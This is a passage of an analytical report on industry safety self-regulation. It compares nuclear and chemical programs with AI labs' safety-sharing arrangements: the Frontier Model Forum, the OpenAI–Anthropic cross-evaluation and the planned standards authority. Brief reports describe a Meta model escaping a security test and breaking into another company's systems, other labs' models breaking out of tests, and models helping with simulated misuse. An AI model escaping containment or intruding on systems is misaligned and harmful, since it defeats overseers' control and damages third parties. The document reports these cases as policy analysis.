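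So a weak operator gets practical help from people who run better plants. In a presentation on how INPO works, its chief executive, James Ellis, listed employees on loan from member companies and evaluators from other plants. He also listed ways to pressure poor performers, including numerical grades, disapproval from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place describes the same program at Koeberg in South Africa and Byron in Illinois.

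In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of nuclear safety after the accident, Joseph Rees considers this a surprising success for self-regulation. NRC chair Ho Nieh calls INPO's checks "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Nieh previously worked at INPO on loan from a utility, so this is an insider's opinion. Because every operator joined, nobody can compare members with non-members to measure how much of the improvement INPO caused.

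New companies are harder to bring into INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, only one belongs to INPO's program for reactor suppliers, according to E&E News. Some of these startups have a different safety culture from the existing operators. They have not yet run a commercial plant alongside those operators, so they may see less reason to accept INPO's inspections.

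### Chemical firms after Bhopal

The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, had much less power over its members. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that only people near the plants distinguished one company from another. These polls are good evidence that one firm's accident can harm its competitors.

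The industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all members to take part. Members agreed to more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets and graded its own progress. At the time of the study, the association held workshops on good practice and had recently begun offering help to members that were falling behind. It had never expelled a firm for failing to meet the requirements.

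King and Lenox examined about 1,500 firms with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care's members included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members made up about a tenth of the firms but owned roughly a third of the facilities. Larger firms, better-known firms and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to belong, as were firms that polluted more than others of their size and type.

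This pattern fits Olson's argument that the firms with the most at stake provide a shared good. King and Lenox suggest that a company such as DuPont might even give proprietary technology to poor performers if it gained more from a better industry reputation than from keeping the technology secret. They did not test whether any company did so.

King and Lenox measured performance by each facility's toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous the chemicals were. Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar facilities. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that version of the test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Membership did not appear to speed up improvement in either version.

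The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse at the start. The study covers pollution, so it does not show whether Responsible Care made accidents less likely.

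King and Lenox argue that the program attracted firms that wanted its reputation without doing the work, and that membership protected bad performers from criticism by making them look like good ones. King concludes in a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that successful programs need outside pressure and impartial checks on whether members comply.

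### Keeping weak partners and helping them

The two safety programs support part of the shared-hazard argument. Firms of similar size or standing are more likely to work together in product research, whereas in the safety programs strong firms accepted weak ones as members, and dirtier firms were especially likely to join Responsible Care. But a firm can belong to a safety program without getting safer. INPO sent experienced staff into weak plants, while Responsible Care relied mainly on codes, meetings and gentle pressure.

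Most smaller chemical firms did not join Responsible Care. In the alliance model, links place no burden on a weak firm, but Responsible Care required firms to change how they were run. Firms without a well-known brand to protect had less reason to make those changes. A small AI developer might likewise turn down a frontier lab's safety methods if they came with inspections or limits on its models.

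INPO's success is also weaker evidence than it seems that shared hazards overcome rivalry. A utility in Illinois does not lose customers when a plant in Pennsylvania runs better. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so sharing did little to hurt their market position. In the first section's model of firms in separate markets, every firm shares even without a risk of accidents. Frontier labs sell similar products to the same customers worldwide, which makes them more like chemical firms than nuclear operators.

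Peer evaluation would also expose more trade secrets in AI than it does in nuclear power. An engineer on loan from a rival AI lab would see training methods and unreleased models, while an evaluator from another utility can study how a plant trains its operators without learning anything that would win customers. AI developers could use independent evaluators instead, but would lose some of the knowledge that makes INPO's visits useful.

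INPO can also rely on a regulator, the NRC, that can close plants. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of an operator, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. American AI developers do not need an operating license from an equivalent agency. Insurers could apply some of the same pressure, but only if developers needed their coverage and insurers could tell a safe lab from a dangerous one.

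Companies in the nuclear, chemical and oil industries could have foreseen that one firm's accident would hurt the rest, but they did not set up industry-wide safety programs until after a disaster. In the oil industry, a spill by one company can bring restrictions on all of them. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body modeled on INPO, possibly with evaluations that would go to insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). Claims Journal reported that the commission's co-chair, William Reilly, wanted this in addition to strong federal regulation.

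## Which AI developers share safety research with which

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on AI safety and security. By late 2026 the leading labs had also tested each other's models, begun planning a body to set safety standards, and signed an accord with the White House.

If the alliance model of Heydari and colleagues applies to these companies, the leaders should link with each other, weaker developers should link among themselves, and the leaders should turn down weaker developers that want to join them. The record up to December 2026 contains many links among leaders, few among weaker developers, and very little about who turned down whom.

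### The Frontier Model Forum

Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined after the four founders. According to the Forum, both had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of making them safer.

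The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed three conditions for joining in 2024. A member must have the skill and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and support safety research. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years. A strong firm in the alliance model would care whether a newcomer's research is as good as the members' own, but none of the conditions requires this.

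For membership, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer less than about a year behind the leaders could therefore pass the capability test. The Forum chose this definition to include more companies than those with the very best models.

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats, and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

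The shared research is mostly threat information. A report that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard helps a rival fix the weakness, but it doesn't make the rival's model much cheaper or better. Sharing such reports therefore does little harm to a frontier lab's market position, and it protects the lab from an accident that could hurt the whole industry.

News of a dangerous capability is more sensitive. The confidential channel in Ding's model works because rivals don't hear the warning, but the Forum's members include a leading lab's closest rivals, so a lab with a secret lead would probably be slow to warn the Forum.

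The members also share lessons learned about safety and work together on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. In March 2025 the Forum proposed that developers publish some results from tests of a model's biological knowledge, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest inside the company. A paper on biological risk thresholds followed in May (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

Even the Frontier Model Forum thinks companies need more encouragement to share. In a paper on information sharing and incident response, the Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections.

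### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic on each other's models

The clearest two-way exchange of research took place outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in many tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but also got more wrong.

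Each lab learned how its models performed on tests it had not designed. A lab's own staff cannot easily provide this, because they may build the same blind spots into the tests and the training. Each lab also kept most of its research private, since the other needed access to its models but not an explanation of how they were trained. The exchange was more like a joint project on one problem than the full sharing in the alliance model.

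The companies kept competing throughout, but two labs can evidently maintain limited cooperation on safety during a commercial dispute. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, Wired reported.

### The planned standards authority

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 that an American organization test the most powerful AI systems before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI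 standards body*, 2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies hope to launch the body, whose name is tentative, by early 2027. They want to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its powers to enforce them are still unclear.

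By early December the companies had apparently not launched the body or said whether smaller developers could join. Developers outside the body can read and follow any standards it publishes, but they will miss much of the useful information if members also discuss their incidents in detail.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behavior and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee should oversee the monitoring and the internal checks.

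The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and identify best practices. The accord creates no new legal duties. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

Auditors could spread good practice without direct sharing between labs. An auditor that works for several developers sees how each one monitors its models and can notice when one lacks a control that the others have. Confidentiality rules will limit what the auditor can pass on, but it could describe a common mistake without naming the client.

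In August, a Meta model got onto the internet during a security test and broke into another company's systems because an outside testing firm, Irregular, had set up the test wrongly. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Irregular called it the same type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A small developer that uses outside testers could make the same mistake, and a frontier lab gives up almost nothing by sharing the warning.

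| Arrangement | Companies | What they share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Threat information |
| Other Forum work | The same six | Lessons learned, ways to evaluate risks | Good practice, some research |
| 2025 joint evaluation | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to models, test results | Research |
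| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Rules for testing, incident reports and auditors | Standards |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Regular meetings on standards and best practices | Standards |

### Links among the leaders

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the strongest public models, and all three take part in everything in the table except the joint evaluation, which did not include Google. Chance is a poor explanation for this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy for managing severe risks by December 2025. Three companies drawn at random from that list would have a 1 in 220 chance of being these three.

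However, the Forum's members are unequal. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft build their own models, but these trail the leading labs' models. Amazon's deal with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI already give those labs something valuable. Meta has no comparable stake in either lab but is still a member.

In the model, a strong firm can keep a partner that is some way behind. When research is very expensive and six firms compete, it keeps a partner that is more than 37% as productive as itself. Members also pay fees, which could make up for weaker research, but the fees fund the Forum rather than the leading labs.

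xAI's absence from the Forum in June 2026 is harder to explain by research productivity, because the company trains large models and has published a safety policy. Its founder, Elon Musk, has fought OpenAI in court for years, and that may matter more than any gap in research.

In April 2026, the leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began sharing ways to detect Chinese developers distilling their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that relays reporting by Bloomberg. They aimed to stop distillation because it lets weaker rivals gain from their research without an alliance. This cooperation fits the prediction that strong firms keep their results from weaker ones, but it concerns protecting models from being copied, not making them safe.

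### Links among smaller developers

Smaller developers have formed few links with each other for safety research, though agreements between them should be easy to reach because neither side would give much more than it gets.

Weaker AI developers make commercial deals with each other. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cohere made a deal to acquire the German developer Aleph Alpha and is looking for partners in other "middle powers". But an acquisition combines two weak firms into a larger one, whereas the firms in the alliance model stay separate.

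The nearest thing to a joint safety effort among open developers is the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta started in December 2023 with dozens of companies and universities. Its interests include tools for testing the safety of models. Meta belongs to both the Alliance and the Forum. In China, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments cover how each company will behave and don't require the companies to share research.

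The shortage of links between weak firms is not strong evidence against the model, because the burden of meetings and contracts, like legal risk, ends those links first. For example, two developers with one safety researcher each may find that arranging an exchange takes more time than it saves.

Developers that release their models' weights also have less need for private arrangements to share research. Anyone can download these models, test them and publish the results, so the developers can learn from researchers they have no contact with.

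### Links between leaders and smaller developers

There is no well-documented case of a frontier lab turning down a smaller developer's request for safety research. Labs may refuse such requests in private, or smaller developers may never ask. The model assumes that a weaker firm always wants an alliance with a stronger one, but Cohere's public complaint is about who writes the rules.

Four companies on METR's list are not in any of the arrangements in the table: Cohere, G42 in Abu Dhabi, Naver in South Korea and the American startup Magic. All four have published a safety policy and so meet at least part of the Forum's requirements. They may have failed the capability test, declined to pay for three years, or not applied. Mistral is not on METR's list.

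The earlier formula for very expensive research gives some idea of how weak they would have to be for a leader to refuse them. Suppose the twelve companies on METR's list compete with each other, and either three or six strong ones already share research. A strong firm then turns down a weak one whose θ is below these values:

| Strong firms that already share | If all the weak firms share with each other | If the weak firms have no links |
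|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

At least for research, the Forum's six members are probably more open to a newcomer than the three companies planning the standards authority are, because a larger group is easier to join.

A weak firm without links is also a better partner, because it does more research than one that shares with many rivals, and less of its output has already reached the lab's other competitors. The shortage of links among smaller developers should therefore make frontier labs more willing to partner with them. If labs still refuse, the reason is probably something other than the productivity gap, unless that gap is very wide.

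Some safety knowledge already reaches smaller developers through public bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several leading labs and publishes much of what it finds. In October 2026 the institute announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers on technical best practice, which could later form the basis of formal standards. It does not plan to make these practices compulsory. The institute comes close to the connecting role that Mauleon and colleagues have in mind for public bodies, but it can pass on only what the labs let it see and publish.

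### Whether leaders publish less as their lead grows

A frontier lab that pulls further ahead might start to publish less. Testing this would require yearly counts of each company's safety papers and released tools, and the existing figures aren't enough. The comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* stops in March 2025 and leaves out smaller developers. METR's list covers the right companies but counts policies rather than research.

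METR's list shows that developers other than the leaders are also willing to publish safety policies. Twenty companies had promised one since 2024, and twelve had published theirs by December 2025, including OpenAI and the much smaller developer Magic. However, a policy describes how a developer will handle risks, and a rival can copy it without learning any new technique.

Raw counts of papers could also mislead. Suppose a lab makes 40 safety findings one year and publishes 30 of them, then makes 100 the next year and publishes 50. It has published two thirds more findings, but the share it publishes has fallen from 75% to 50%. Frontier labs have grown quickly, so a rising number of papers would be weak evidence of their willingness to share.

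The individual cases from 2026 don't suggest that the leading labs have stopped publishing. Google released its finding about graded reasoning in October, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. But labs choose which findings to release. Reports of accidents help rivals less than a method that makes a model more reliable, and the accidents might soon have become public anyway, because the owners of the affected systems would have known about them.

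### Other reasons for the pattern

The companies in these arrangements differ from the ones outside in more than research productivity.

**Nationality.** All eight companies in the table are American. Chinese developers are the clearest evidence that productivity isn't the whole explanation. Nolan describes the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as close to the American frontier, so these companies could well pass the Forum's capability test. Yet the leading labs' effort against distillation targets them. The US government treats Chinese access to American AI as a threat, which gives the labs good reason to keep Chinese developers out however strong their research is. Nationality cannot explain why American companies such as Magic, Nvidia and xAI are outside the Forum, and it's a weak reason to exclude a Canadian or French developer.

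Caution about antitrust law probably explains what the companies share better than whom they share it with. The Forum involved its members' lawyers in drafting the agreement, and threat information is safe for competitors to discuss. But an agreement among the largest labs is more likely to worry a regulator than one between a large lab and a small one, so caution should favor links between large and small labs, and those are the links that are missing.

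The Forum's rules on capability and funding would keep out many small developers even if no member objected to them. Members' representatives sit on the Forum's board, so the rules could be a way for strong firms to refuse weak ones. They could equally be meant to limit the work of running the Forum, since a member that can't test a frontier model or attend the workshops makes more work for everyone else.

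A list of prompts that defeat safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and each new alliance member adds another possible source of a leak. If each member has an independent 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with six members and 33% with twenty. A developer that has released its model's weights also gets less use out of the list, because it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. These are good reasons to restrict information about attacks, but they don't apply to most research on training methods, such as a warning not to grade a model's written reasoning.

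Leading developers may cooperate to bring about rules that burden smaller firms. A safety standard that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% at one that takes in $200 million. A leader could gain from such a standard even if it gave away all its safety research. This explanation predicts that leaders will cooperate most on standards, and both the planned authority and the accord concern standards. It also predicts that leaders will want the rules to cover smaller developers, while the alliance model predicts only that they will leave those developers alone.

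In August 2026, leading companies agreed to the government's voluntary framework for reviewing models. According to Nolan, it appears to cover only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so developers trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles. Some makers of open models still expect it to hurt them, because customers may prefer a model the government has approved. Smaller developers also worry that a few dominant companies shaped the framework in private.

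### The charge of a cartel and the labs' reply

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has made the fullest case against the leading developers' plans. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published in September 2026, he accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them for everyone.

Gomez compares the plan to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose ratings counted under its rules, and it never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The rating firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez's other example is the European car industry, which won an antitrust exemption in 1985 by arguing that makers of complex, safety-critical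 machines needed control over who sold and repaired them.

The comparison with rating agencies fits one part of the plan. The Standards Authority would certify outside auditors, and Hassabis expected most of the money for such a body to come from the industry it tests. If it certified only a few auditors and kept its criteria vague, it could repeat the problem Gomez describes. The comparison applies much less to sharing research, since a lab doesn't decide who may enter the market by sharing a safety method. Cohere also competes with the companies it criticizes.

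Criticism has also come from people who don't run rival labs. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the AI giants wanted "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. Earlier in the year, company leaders proposed a shared framework for setting standards to the G7 governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the proposal only if governments and civil society were involved and the rules could be enforced.

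The labs can reply that self-governance was not their first choice. Stan reports that they first wanted a body with federal oversight and went ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. Sam Altman also called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council in September. Hassabis's reason for industry funding was that testing the strongest models takes expensive computing power and people whom the leading labs would otherwise hire.

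This is a good answer to the claim that the labs want to escape government, but a weaker one to Gomez, because government-backed standards could burden small developers more than voluntary standards would. Published entry rules, with fees that rise with revenue and votes for smaller developers, would answer Gomez.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A small developer would have less to fear from standards that its competitors did not write, but people outside the labs may know less about how the strongest models fail.

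### What so few companies can show

The Forum and the accord each connect 15 pairs of companies. Six pairs appear in both, so together they link 24 of the 28 possible pairs among eight companies. All 24 links come from only two agreements, one of which is about standards, and the same three companies are at the center of both. Studies of other industries would still count them as 24 research links, but they vary too little for any statistical method to separate the effect of productivity from the effects of nationality, size and security.

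The Forum includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so the leading developers do not deal only with their equals. A strong model is not enough for membership, since xAI and the leading Chinese developers are outside.

The Forum's membership is weaker evidence about the model's main prediction, that strong firms drop partners that fall behind. The Forum had the same six members in June 2026 as when Amazon and Meta joined, though the relative strength of their AI models had changed a good deal. This doesn't establish that strong labs keep sharing with members that fall behind, because sharing is voluntary and a lab can send a weaker member less without expelling it. The leaders could already be exchanging their best findings only among themselves.

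The Forum could settle part of this without revealing secrets by publishing how many reports each member sends and receives. The standards authority's admission decisions will be another test. If the authority rejects a smaller developer that is willing to pay and able to keep secrets, the leaders' reasons will be easier to judge.
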